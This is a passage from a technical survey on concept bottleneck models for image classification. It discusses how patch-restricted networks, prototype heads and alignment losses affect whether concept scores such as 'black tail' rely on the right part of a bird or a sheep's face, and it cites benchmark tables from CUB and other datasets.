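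Training can reinforce this choice, because max-pooling passes the gradient only to the position with the highest value (*Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization*, 2017). A training step on this photograph would therefore adjust the network according to the head patch and ignore the tail patch. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) notes that low scores elsewhere don't affect the pooled score, so a network with max-pooling needs to find only one distinctive part of an object. In that paper's image classifier, switching from average pooling to max-pooling raised the error in locating objects only modestly, from 56.4% to 57.8%.

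A network also needs features that each depend on only one patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, obtained such features by modifying ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Its 3×3 convolutions combine each position with its eight neighbours, so the receptive field grows with every such layer. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of them with 1×1 convolutions, which use only one position. This capped the receptive field of the resulting networks, called BagNets, at 9, 17 or 33 pixels.

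BagNets classify images by averaging the class scores of all patches, without using the patches' positions. With 33-pixel patches, their top five predictions included the correct ImageNet class 87.6% of the time. A small patch therefore often reveals the class, which is a problem for concept predictors. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks recognised flamingos by their beaks, and tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If a patch on the beak identifies the species, a "black tail" head can use that patch to infer the colour of the tail.

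### Sheep faces with a label for every region

A label for each region would directly correct the head patch in the example. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, had such labels for a CBM that grades pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. A detector finds the eyes, ears and nose, and a network encodes each cropped region. The concepts are eight states from a clinical scale, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed". The model compares each crop's features with CLIP's text vectors for the states that apply to that part, and a softmax turns the similarities into scores that add up to 1.

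Each state's image score is the highest score among the regions that could show it, so a normal ear can't dilute a sign of pain in the other. A linear label predictor uses the eight image scores to choose one of three pain levels.

The concept loss applies to the regions before max-pooling, so an ear that annotators labelled "flat" adds to the loss if it scores highly for "rotated", even when the other ear determines the image score. The table compares this model with three variants. Agreement on pain is given as Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

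| Version | Concept accuracy | Agreement on pain (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.801 | 0.524 |
| Without region labels | 0.109 | 0.528 |
| Without mixing between regions | 0.911 | 0.446 |
| With three rounds of mixing | 0.913 | 0.412 |

Removing the region labels left the pain grades as good as before but made the concept scores useless. The label predictor still received only eight numbers named after clinical states, and each number still came from the appropriate part of the face, apart from the mixing described below. Without the region labels, these two restrictions were not enough to make the numbers match their names.

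The main model isn't fully region-restricted, because it mixes each region's features with those of the other regions before scoring the concepts. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that this makes the score for an eye depend partly on the ears and nose, which would explain why concept accuracy rose when they removed the mixing. By that explanation, three rounds of mixing should have given the lowest concept accuracy, but they gave the same accuracy as none. The benefit of keeping regions strictly separate therefore remains uncertain, especially with only 484 photographs.

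Concept accuracy is also a poor guide here because most regions look normal. Always predicting the most common state for each part would be right 86.9% of the time, more often than the main model. The main model is still useful for rarer signs of pain, as it recognised 53% of rotated ears (9% of all ears) and 59% of partly closed eyes (14% of all eyes).

The model did badly on noses. The most severe nose state occurs once among the 332 labelled noses, yet in a sample of twelve test images the model assigned it to six of the eleven noses. Annotators had labelled all six as relaxed, and the label predictor used the score for the severe state as evidence against pain. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the nose head had learned some other visual cue that pain-free sheep share. Because of the mixing, that cue may lie outside the nose.

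### Shrinking the patch on CUB

CUB has concept labels for whole images but not for regions, so training has to determine which patch supports each concept. Saralajew and colleagues tested how this works with patches of different sizes. At each position n, their model computes a vector zₙⱼ for concept j and compares it with a learned concept vector pⱼ:

sⱼ(x) = maxₙ cos(zₙⱼ, pⱼ)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors and lies between −1 and 1. They trained these models on class-level concept labels alone, because adding the label loss lowered concept accuracy. They then froze the concept scores and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from them. The classifier's accuracy measures how much information the scores contain about the species.

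| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Share of the image (%) | Concept accuracy (%) | Concept AUC (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | – | 95.8 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.6 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 15.9 |

Going from ResNet50 to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29 points. The ResNet50 scores evidently contain a lot of species information that the model doesn't need to get most concept labels right. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that BagNets differ from ResNet50 in more than their receptive field, so some of the drop may have another cause.

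Smaller patches make concept predictions less accurate. A patch 9 pixels wide can show a colour but not the shape of a wing. BagNet-9's concept accuracy is 76.2%, lower than the 79.4% of the CBM in Bader and colleagues' tests that hardly ever reported an attribute. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model can get close to 80% by predicting that every concept is absent. BagNet-9's AUC of 74% shows that its scores still contain some information, but they are no use as yes-or-no answers.

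To estimate how much information grounded scores should contain about a bird's species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on CUB's instance-level concept labels, without images. The best one, a small neural network, identified the species of 37.5% of the birds. They treat this as a rough reference because the labels contain many errors. They take the 43% for BagNet-33 as a sign that its scores contain about as much species information as the labels.

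This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the model with 43% accuracy learned from class-level labels, and each species has a unique set of those. A model that predicted them perfectly would identify every bird, so the 43% should be compared with 100%. It may only reflect how well a small patch can predict class-level labels. When BagNet-33 was trained on instance-level labels, its scores gave a species accuracy of only 25%, well below the reference.

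### Why each concept needs its own head

The model computes a separate vector zₙⱼ for each concept because cosine scoring works badly with a shared one. If all concepts used the same vector zₙ and two of them scored 0.9 at the same position, both concept vectors would lie within about 26° of zₙ. They would then be at most 52° apart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. "Yellow wing" and "striped wing" could therefore both score highly on one patch only if their concept vectors were similar, which would make them hard to tell apart on other birds. With separate heads, each concept has its own vector at every position, so both can score highly on a patch without having similar concept vectors.

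Replacing the separate heads with a shared one lowered concept accuracy by 13 points for both models, to 82.5% for ResNet50 and 77.2% for BagNet-33. The accuracy of species predictions made from the scores fell by 7 points for ResNet50 and 22 points for BagNet-33. A plausible reason is that every ResNet50 feature covers most of the bird, so different concepts can peak at different positions even when they describe the same wing. In a BagNet, the wing's colour and pattern have to be predicted from the same few patches that show the wing.

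An ordinary CBM avoids the conflict by using dot products, which also depend on the lengths of the vectors. A long feature vector can raise many concept scores at once, whatever the image shows. In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the length of the feature vector and the number of concepts with saturated scores. Switching that model to cosine scoring lowered its concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but its species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, so vector length had evidently carried much of the species information.

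### The winning patch is often on the head

A BagNet-33 score comes from one patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so the position of the peak is exact, unlike in Grad-CAM or attention maps. For example, if the peak for "black tail" is on the head, the score comes from the head.

The table shows how often the peak was within about 34 pixels of the correct part in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part | Class-level labels (%) | Instance-level labels (%) |
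|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. A predictor trained on these labels only needs to identify the species, and the head is the most useful part for identifying many species. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers 7% of the image, so a random position would be within 34 pixels of the tail at most 7% of the time. The model's patches were that close only 1% of the time, which means that it consistently chose patches away from the tail.

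Instance-level labels reduced the ratio of the head score to the body score from 4.4 to 1.3. The lower score for head concepts matters less than it seems to, because a model that uses the head for every concept locates head concepts correctly by default. Scores for tails and legs stayed near chance. When two parts had the same attribute, the peak was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, both little better than guessing.

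Saralajew and colleagues suggest that tails and legs are hard to locate because they are small and at the edge of the bird, and because the model's positions are 8 pixels apart. That spacing can't explain misses of more than 34 pixels. Another likely reason is that a small patch of black feathers looks much the same on a tail as on a wing. The restriction that keeps the head's markings out of a tail patch also removes the surroundings that would identify it as a tail. Larger patches would include those surroundings, along with more clues to the species.

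### What changes when each image has its own labels

CUB's instance-level labels agree with the class-level ones on 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the 55% of labels that annotators were certain about raises the agreement to just 84%, so annotator uncertainty isn't the main cause of the disagreements. In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator recorded an attribute that is labelled absent at the class level, for example because only a minority of the species has it. In the other 35%, which include the hidden tails, the annotator didn't record an attribute that is labelled present at the class level.

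Labels marking a concept as present (1s) are still less reliable than those marking it as absent (0s), because there are far fewer 1s. If about a fifth of class-level labels are 1s, these figures imply that annotators contradicted about 30% of the 1s and 15% of the 0s.

Instance-level labels can give a predictor a lower loss for using the right evidence. Suppose a species always has a black tail, but the tail is visible in only 70% of its photographs. Under class-level labels, a predictor that recognises the species from the head can return a score near 1 every time, with almost no loss. If annotators mark "black tail" only when they can see it, that predictor's lowest possible average loss is 0.61, which it gets by returning 0.7 every time. A predictor that uses the tail can still achieve a loss close to zero.

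Saralajew and colleagues weakened this incentive by applying a weight of only 0.1 to labels for attributes that annotators couldn't see. In the example, the head-based predictor's best score is then 0.96, and its loss falls to 0.13 per image. Discounting uncertain labels is sensible when they are noisy, but here it also removes most of the penalty for ignoring a hidden tail. This may partly explain why instance-level labels helped so little with tails. Instance-level labels also still follow the species closely, since most birds of a species look alike.

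Concept accuracy does not reflect the improvement in localization. When tested against instance-level labels, the BagNet-33 model trained on those labels was 74.8% accurate, while the same model trained on class-level labels was 80.0% accurate, even though it located concepts worse on every part except the head. Choosing between them by concept accuracy would therefore select the model that relies more on the head.

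Instance-level labels don't help every concept. In Furby and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, predictors trained with class-level labels used better-placed evidence for some concepts, such as lung opacity.

### Hiding the part from a restricted model

Max-pooling makes a removal test easier to interpret. Unless the blur itself creates a high-scoring patch, hiding the tail changes the "black tail" score only if the highest-scoring patch overlaps the tail. The score then falls to that of the best remaining patch. If the score barely drops, either the highest-scoring patch was elsewhere or another patch scored nearly as high.

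In the BagNet-33 model with class-level labels, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.437 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The drop was 0.355 larger than with a random mask and 0.153 larger than with a mask over an unrelated part. Taken alone, these averages suggest that the scores are fairly well grounded.

Blurring the relevant part lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 but those of other concepts by only 0.135. It changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases for the head and 13.9% for other parts. Together with the peak positions, these results show that the restricted model depends on small pieces of the image, but on the wrong pieces for most of the body. The audit includes no removal test for the model trained on instance-level labels, so it is unclear how much those labels reduce the drop for head masks or increase it for other parts.

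### Depth and regularisation in synthetic pictures

Raman and colleagues, by contrast, found that a concept predictor's depth mattered more than its receptive field. They trained small convolutional networks on synthetic pictures of shapes and measured locality leakage, the most that changes outside a concept's region could alter its prediction. Networks with more layers had higher leakage. Because extra layers usually also add parameters and enlarge the receptive field, they built further series of networks that held either the parameter count or the receptive field constant.

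The trend persisted when they added noise to the pictures, but it didn't carry over to fully connected networks. With five units per layer, leakage fell from 0.63 with one layer to 0.49 with three. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.40, so these figures show little more than that leakage didn't clearly increase. In a fully connected network, the first layer already receives every pixel, so extra layers aren't needed to bring in distant parts of the picture.

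General methods for making networks more robust didn't solve the problem either.

- **Early stopping.** By the time a network predicted all concepts correctly, its leakage was at least 0.9. No point in training combined perfect accuracy with low leakage.
- **Weight decay.** Penalising large weights brought leakage down to 0.5, but only at a strength that also reduced accuracy. Without a loss of accuracy, it stayed at 0.6 or above.
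- **Adversarial training.** Adding a loss on deliberately altered pictures left leakage at 0.8 or more in networks with six or seven layers, and increased it in shallow ones.
- **Pruning.** Removing the smallest weights reduced leakage at no cost only in networks with few layers. In larger ones, accuracy fell first.

These results don't contradict the CUB audit, because the two studies measure different things. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much species information the scores contain on ordinary photographs, where a bird's head helps to predict its tail. Locality leakage measures how far artificial changes can move a score, even when nothing else in the picture helps to predict the concept. A score can therefore have a locality leakage of 1 and still contain no information beyond the concept. Raman and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their measure of how much each predicted concept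 reveals about the others stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth, while locality leakage varied widely.

Max-pooling over BagNet patches confines each concept score to a single patch. In an ordinary network, a small receptive field limits what one feature can contain, but later layers can combine features from all positions, so the concept score can still depend on more than one place.

Even this model would probably do badly on Raman and colleagues' test. If the highest-scoring patch for "black tail" lies on the tail, no change elsewhere can lower the score, but a change elsewhere can raise it by creating a patch that scores higher. For example, someone could leave a bird's white tail untouched and paint something on the background that the model scores as a black tail. To prevent this, the designer has to fix in advance which region each concept may use, as the sheep model does when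 it doesn't mix regions. That requires a reliable detector for every part, and the model can still respond to the wrong property of the right region, as the sheep model did with noses.

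## Concept heads built on prototypes

A prototype-based concept head learns vectors, called prototypes, that each represent a recurring visual part, such as a striped wing. It compares the image features at every position with these prototypes and computes concept scores from the strongest matches.

A prototype-based concept head picks the best-matching position in the feature map, but the feature at that position may already depend on the whole image. Unlike a region-restricted head, it therefore doesn't limit which pixels can affect a score. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, for example, the best match depended on a single small patch with BagNet-33 but could depend on most or all of the image with ResNet50.

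Most prototype-based heads follow ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019 that has no named concepts. On CUB, it usually has ten prototypes for each species and predicts the species from how well they match the image. During training, it replaces each prototype with the most similar feature vector from a training photograph of the same species. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) call this arguably the most important stage of training, because it ties each prototype to something a person can look at.

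### From prototypes to concept scores

Huang and colleagues, who introduced the trustworthiness score, suspected that ordinary CBMs score poorly on it because they average features over the whole image. They replaced the averaging with prototypes in a model they released as ProtoCBM, which works in four steps.

1. A pretrained network turns the image x into a grid of feature vectors, with one vector zₙ for each position n.

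2. The model compares every position with each of 2,000 prototypes pₘ. The similarities between one prototype and all the positions form that prototype's similarity map.

3. The highest value in the map becomes the prototype's activation:

   aₘ(x) = maxₙ Sim(zₙ, pₘ)

4. A linear layer adds up the activations to give a raw score for each concept j, and a label predictor computes the species from the concept scores:

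   lⱼ(x) = Σₘ wⱼₘ aₘ(x)

The prototypes are unnamed, and learned weights wⱼₘ determine how much each one contributes to a concept such as "black tail". The *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* instead gives each concept a single prototype and uses CLIP to guide it.

To make a concept map, Huang and colleagues average the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept. This leaves out the other 1,990 prototypes, which also contribute to the score. Suppose the top ten each add 0.5 to the raw score for "black tail" and the others add an average of 0.005 each. The top ten then contribute 5 and the rest almost 10, so a map that peaks exactly on the tail accounts for only about a third of the score. Because the ten prototypes are chosen by weight alone, the map also uses the same ten for every photograph, including photographs in which they barely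 match anything.

### Three alignment losses

The map shows the right part only if the feature at each position describes the same position in the image and the concept gives its largest weights to prototypes that match the right part. Huang and colleagues add two losses for the first condition and one for the second.

**Cross-layer alignment** uses the network's early layers as a guide, because their features have small receptive fields and stay close to the pixels. For both an early and a late feature map, the method computes the similarity between every pair of positions. The loss makes the late similarities match the early ones:

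L_CLA = (1/E) Σₑ ‖φ(z_late⁽ᵉ⁾) − φ(z_early⁽ᵉ⁾)‖²

Here φ is the table of pairwise similarities and e is the width of the windows compared. Huang and colleagues set E to 2, so they compare single positions and then two-by-two windows. The early similarities are a fixed target, so if the early features of the head and the wing differ, their late features should differ too.

**Cross-image alignment** flips or rotates the photograph and requires the feature map to change in the same way:

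L_CIA = ‖f(Aug(x)) − Aug(f(x))‖²

Here f computes the feature map, and Aug is the flip or rotation. The second term is again a fixed target, so training can't minimize the loss by shrinking all features to zero.

**Prediction alignment** acts on the concept maps. It needs a list that groups the concepts by body part, so that "black tail" and "forked tail" belong together. Let kⱼ(x) be the centroid of the map for concept j, and let T be the number of groups. One loss pulls the centroids within a group together, and the other pushes the groups apart:

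L_group = (1/T) Σ_g Σ_{i≠j in g} ‖kᵢ(x) − kⱼ(x)‖²

L_division = −(1/T²) Σ_{g≠h} Σ_{i in g, j in h} ‖kᵢ(x) − kⱼ(x)‖²

Neither loss uses the true location of a part. If there were only two groups, one for head concepts and one for tail concepts, swapping their maps would change neither loss. Only the concept labels can determine which group belongs where, but ProtoCBM uses Koh and colleagues' class-level labels, which a model can often predict from the bird's head alone. The division loss also rewards large distances between parts that are close together on a real bird, such as the belly and breast.

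### Better maps at no cost in accuracy

The table shows the trustworthiness score and species accuracy as Huang and colleagues added each part of the method. ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and Swin-S is a transformer.

| Version | ResNet18: score | ResNet18: accuracy (%) | DenseNet121: score | DenseNet121: accuracy (%) | Swin-S: score | Swin-S: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
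| Ordinary CBM | 22.6 | 77.2 | 24.6 | 78.8 | 11.7 | 81.5 |
| Prototypes | 44.6 | 77.2 | 45.9 | 81.3 | 30.2 | 83.5 |
| + cross-layer alignment | 51.2 | 77.8 | 49.6 | 80.8 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| + prediction alignment | 57.6 | 77.9 | 65.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 83.5 |
| + cross-image alignment | 62.8 | 78.6 | 70.2 | 81.0 | 42.4 | 83.7 |

The full model scored 62.8 to 70.5 with the five convolutional networks and 42.4 to 47.2 with the three transformers. It classified species about as accurately as networks without a bottleneck, which reached 78.8% with ResNet18 and 83.4% with Swin-S.

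The gain from the first step is hard to interpret because the measurement changes along with the model. Huang and colleagues scored ordinary CBMs using Grad-CAM++ maps and ProtoCBM using its own similarity maps. On transformers, where Grad-CAM++ maps did no better than random positions, much of the gain could come from the new type of map. On DenseNet121, a post-hoc CBM evaluated with Grad-CAM++ scored 46.4, slightly more than the plain prototype version.

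The later steps all use the same kind of map, so comparing them is fairer. Prediction alignment gave the largest gain of the three losses on four of the five convolutional networks. On DenseNet121, it accounts for 15.9 of the 24.3 points. This loss directly moves the maps that the benchmark tests, so its gains are the least informative about the scores. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which Huang and colleagues added the losses.

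Cross-layer alignment added 3.2 to 9.2 points on the convolutional networks and 1.8 to 5.1 on the transformers. A likely reason for the smaller gains on transformers is that they can mix information from the whole image in their first layer, so their early features indicate position less reliably.

### What the training knows about location

Huang and colleagues emphasise that they use no annotations of where concepts are. That claim holds for keypoints, which they use only at test time, but the model gets location information in two other ways.

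Huang and colleagues crop every photograph to the bird with CUB's bounding boxes. The other CBMs in the benchmark get the same crops, so cropping doesn't favour ProtoCBM, but the benchmark doesn't show how well the maps would work on uncropped photographs. In a separate comparison of models trained on uncropped CUB images, ProtoCBM identified 68.3% of the birds and a post-hoc CBM 58.8%. That comparison, which also covered skin lesions and two sets of everyday images, measured only accuracy.

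The concept groups are the other source, and the competing models don't get them. The groups take almost no work to create on CUB, because the name of a concept such as "gray forehead" already includes the part. But they still add information about which concepts should share a location, and someone would have to supply them for a dataset without such names.

### Dropping the relevant patch

Huang and colleagues also ran a removal test, which doesn't depend on any map. They divided the concepts into ten groups by body part, set the pixels of the relevant part to zero, and measured concept accuracy before and after. The full model and the plain prototype version had similar accuracy on the original photographs, but the full model's accuracy fell much more when the relevant part was removed.

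This is the best evidence that the alignment losses changed what the scores depend on. But like the locality-aware CBM's deletion test, it has no control mask over an unrelated part. It also leaves out the ordinary CBM, so it can't show how much the prototypes themselves helped.

### When similar features come from different pictures

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) raised an early objection to prototypes. Using ProtoPNet on CUB, they showed that image patches with similar features don't always look similar to a person, and that patches that look alike can have different features.

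In one experiment, they took a photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head and added noise too faint for a person to notice, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. In their examples, the same prototype then matched the bird's stomach, often very strongly, and the model still predicted the right species.

In the other experiment, which used no adversary, they saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. For a test photograph of one of those species, the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the uncompressed version than for the compressed one, although the two look nearly the same. The model had learned to use compression artefacts as evidence, but its explanation still showed an ordinary patch of bird.

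The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues mainly concern what a match with a prototype means, although researchers often cite them as evidence that deep features are misaligned with the image. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise only to the patches involved in the match. Later work tested whether a match also depends on pixels elsewhere in the image.

Carmichael and colleagues calculated the receptive fields of the networks in earlier prototype models. In most of these networks, the average feature can depend on every pixel of the image. The lowest share is about 70% of the pixels, in VGG19. ProtoPNet nevertheless shows the location of a match by drawing a small box around the strongest 5% of the enlarged similarity map, even though the match can depend on pixels outside the box.

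In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's activation depends on pixels outside the region it highlights. For each CUB test image, they found the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, searching for changes that would lower the activation. They also tried two changes to training. The first blanks out or adds noise to random rectangles in half of the training images. The second passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and adds an alignment loss that penalises any difference between the two similarity maps.

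| ProtoPNet training | Fall in activation (%) | Species accuracy before (%) | Species accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| Random masking | 5.0 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Random masking and alignment loss | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

Random masking alone removed most of the problem and made the classifier slightly more accurate. The alignment loss alone cut the fall in activation to 2.9%, but accuracy after the changes was only 66.5%. The tested prototype had become stable, but the species prediction still depended on the rest of the picture.

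These are adversarial changes, so they overstate how much the surroundings matter in an ordinary photograph. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that a match can depend heavily on a small area even when the receptive field covers the whole image. They traced each match back through the network's layers to find the pixels it depends on most. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, deleting less than 2% of the image, chosen in this way, removed more than 80% of a prototype's similarity on average.

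The enlarged similarity map doesn't always show where that area is. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 2% of the pixels in order of importance and averaged how much of the similarity remained. For ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet that they trained on uncropped CUB images, 95% remained when they ranked the pixels with the enlarged map and 65% when they used the tracing method. The enlarged map also placed 52% of the test patches almost entirely on the background, compared with 0.5% for the tracing method. For ProtoPNet on cropped images, the two methods were much closer, with 71% and 61% of the similarity remaining.

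ProtoCBM's benchmark uses the same kind of enlarged map, but on cropped images, where the map is less likely to miss the bird. Errors in such a map can make a grounded concept fail the test, or make an ungrounded one pass by placing a peak on the tail when the match depends on something else.

### How far the alignment losses answer the objection

A feature map can be misaligned because a feature sits at the wrong position, or because a feature at the right position also contains information from elsewhere. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of a feature map would be enough to break the link between its positions and the picture. ProtoCBM's cross-layer and cross-image losses both penalise such a swap.

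The cross-layer and cross-image losses don't prevent information from spreading. A network could compute purely local features and then rotate all the features in an image by the same angle in feature space, using a different angle for each species. The rotation preserves the similarities between positions, so the cross-layer loss doesn't change. The cross-image loss doesn't change either, because a flipped photograph shows the same species and its features are rotated by the same angle. But every feature now reveals the species, including the one on the tail, and a prototype for "black tail" can respond to that.

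An earlier version of cross-layer alignment also suggests that matching the layers has limited benefits. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) added it to a species classifier based on ProtoPNet. With ResNet34, the agreement between early and late similarities, which the loss is designed to increase, rose from 12.4% to 70.8%, but the prototypes became only slightly more reliable. The share of prototypes that consistently marked the same body part rose from 67.5% to 70.6%, and the share of cases in which a prototype marked the same parts after random noise was added rose from 69.9% to 72.1%.

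The alignment losses probably make the maps more accurate, and the patch-drop test suggests that they also change the scores, but they can't guarantee that a score depends only on the highlighted area. Running Sacha and colleagues' test on ProtoCBM would show how much the rest of the image still affects the score. None of the three losses addresses Hoffmann and colleagues' other point, that a match at the right place may depend on something a person can't see.

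Carmichael and colleagues limit the spread of information by taking features from earlier layers, which have smaller receptive fields. Their species classifier, PixPNet, reached 75.3% accuracy on uncropped CUB images when the average feature could depend on 9.7% of the image, and 79.8% when it could depend on 52.5%. The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but its features could again depend on the whole image. PixPNet doesn't predict named concepts, so it is unclear how much accuracy a CBM would lose under the same restriction.

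### Prototypes that people can inspect and correct

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) remove the surroundings before the network computes any features. They also object that prototypes in earlier models, including ProtoCBM, are only vectors, so nobody can check what they represent. In their prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM), each prototype is a picture with a list of concepts.

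A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and lips in a photograph of a face, and masks everything else. An encoder turns each part xᵢ into a vector zᵢ. The model compares this with the vector eₘ of every prototype and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

qₘ(xᵢ) = exp(sim(zᵢ, eₘ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, eₖ))

Each prototype has a probability πₘⱼ for every concept j. The part inherits the weighted average of these probabilities:

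P(cⱼ = 1 | xᵢ) = Σₘ qₘ(xᵢ) πₘⱼ

The model rounds the result to 0 or 1 and passes it to the label predictor. If nearly all the weight goes to one prototype, the part gets that prototype's concepts.

Training adds a reconstruction loss to the concept and label losses. This loss measures the squared pixel difference between a part and the prototypes it matches, which discourages matches between parts that look different. Another term spreads the weights over more prototypes so that the model doesn't settle on a few too early.

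Two further steps keep the prototype pictures accurate. The model computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can contain only information from the picture. Halfway through training, the model also replaces every prototype picture with the most similar part of a training image.

The result is a table of pictures and their concepts that a person can read and edit. For example, one row for faces shows a hairstyle with the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The person can correct the concepts in a wrong row or delete it, and can add new pictures.

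Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on pairs of coloured handwritten digits, each pair labelled with its sum. They relabelled 30% of the 3s in the training data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, so some prototypes had the wrong digit in the table. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their digits raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary CBM has no such table, so fixing the same mistake would mean finding the bad labels and retraining.

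With normal labels, PGCM was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM. Concept accuracy in the table is the average of two accuracies, one on present concepts and one on absent concepts.

| Dataset | Image parts | Prototypes | Concept accuracy, CBM (%) | Concept accuracy, PGCM (%) | Label accuracy, CBM (%) | Label accuracy, PGCM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Two digits | 30 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
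| Faces (CelebA) | Skin, hair, lips, nose | 120 | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | Whole image | 350 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

On the digits and faces, masking guarantees that a concept is predicted from the pixels of its own part. For example, lip pixels can affect the hair concepts only by changing where the segmentation network places the edge of the hair. The guarantee requires a good segmenter, and for the faces Colamonaco and colleagues also had to decide which concepts to predict from which part.

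Within a part, the model can still confuse concepts that occur together, because a part inherits all the concepts of its prototype. A brown forked tail needs a prototype with that combination, or it may inherit "black" from a black forked tail. The number of combinations grows quickly. The coloured digits come in ten shapes and three colours, giving 30 combinations, the same as the number of prototypes. More prototypes make the model more accurate, but they make the table longer and harder to check.

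### Whole birds as prototypes

On CUB, PGCM doesn't divide the birds into parts, so nothing stops a bird's head from affecting the prediction of a tail concept. The model receives each photograph as a single vector from a ResNet18 already trained on both the species and the concepts. The reconstruction loss compares these vectors instead of pixels, so it no longer directly discourages matches between birds that look different.

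With 350 prototypes for 200 species, there are fewer than two per species on average. A new photograph is likely to match a bird of the same or a similar species and be given all its concepts, including the colour of a tail that may be hidden. This is close to the extreme case that Saralajew and colleagues described, in which a model recognises the species and looks up its concepts. Someone inspecting the table would find nothing wrong, since each picture could show a typical bird with the correct concepts, and the table doesn't show which features of a new bird made it match.

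The experiments with human corrections support the same conclusion. When a person corrects a concept, PGCM can remove all prototypes that disagree with the correction, which also changes the other concepts. On CUB, this raised concept and species accuracy much faster than correcting concepts one at a time, because bird attributes tend to occur in the same combinations. On the faces, where concepts are less correlated, correcting them one at a time worked better. Relying on these combinations also carries a risk on CUB. Correcting a bird's crown colour can change its "black tail" score without any new evidence from the tail, which helps with a typical bird but can introduce a mistake if the bird is unusual.

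## Separating concepts that occur together

Two concepts co-occur when one helps to predict the other. Most birds with black wings also have black tails, so a predictor can usually get "black tail" right from the wings alone. Location losses, restricted heads and prototypes leave this correlation in the training data and are meant to keep the predictor from exploiting it. Researchers can also weaken the correlation by changing the training images, or add a loss that discourages the model from treating two concepts alike.

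Suppose half of the training birds have black tails, half have black wings, and the two labels agree in 95% of images. A "black tail" predictor that uses only the wings would have 95% concept accuracy on test images with the same mix, which is close to what CBMs achieve on CUB with class-level labels. On birds whose wing and tail colors vary independently, it would be wrong half the time.

In a training set of 5,000 images, only 250 show a bird with one of the two attributes but not the other. The concept loss can distinguish a predictor that uses the tail from one that uses the wings only on those 250 images.

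### Many weak clues can replace one strong one

Theorem 6.1 by Raman and colleagues covers cases in which no single concept is a good substitute. It assumes s clues from concepts the model already knows, where each clue applies in at least a fraction β of images and is wrong in at most a fraction α of those. The error of such a predictor is then at most α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The proof constructs a predictor that checks the clues in order, uses the first one that applies, and outputs "absent" if none does. If the known concepts are wrong in up to a fraction δ of cases, the bound rises by δ.

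With α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 75% for one clue, 22% for five and 5.1% for twenty. CUB has 112 concepts, so there could easily be twenty clues to the colour of a tail.

However, the proof multiplies the probabilities of the clues, which is valid only if they occur independently, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Black wings, a black back and a black nape tend to occur on the same birds. If ten clues all hold in the same 30% of images, none holds in the other 70%, and the second term is 0.7 instead of 0.03. The bound can also be far higher than the actual error. In the example with wings and tails, either the presence or the absence of black wings always applies as a clue, so the error is 5%.

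The theorem shows that a predictor can be accurate without using the concept's own evidence, but not that training will produce such a predictor instead of one that uses the tail.

### Which of two concepts a network learns

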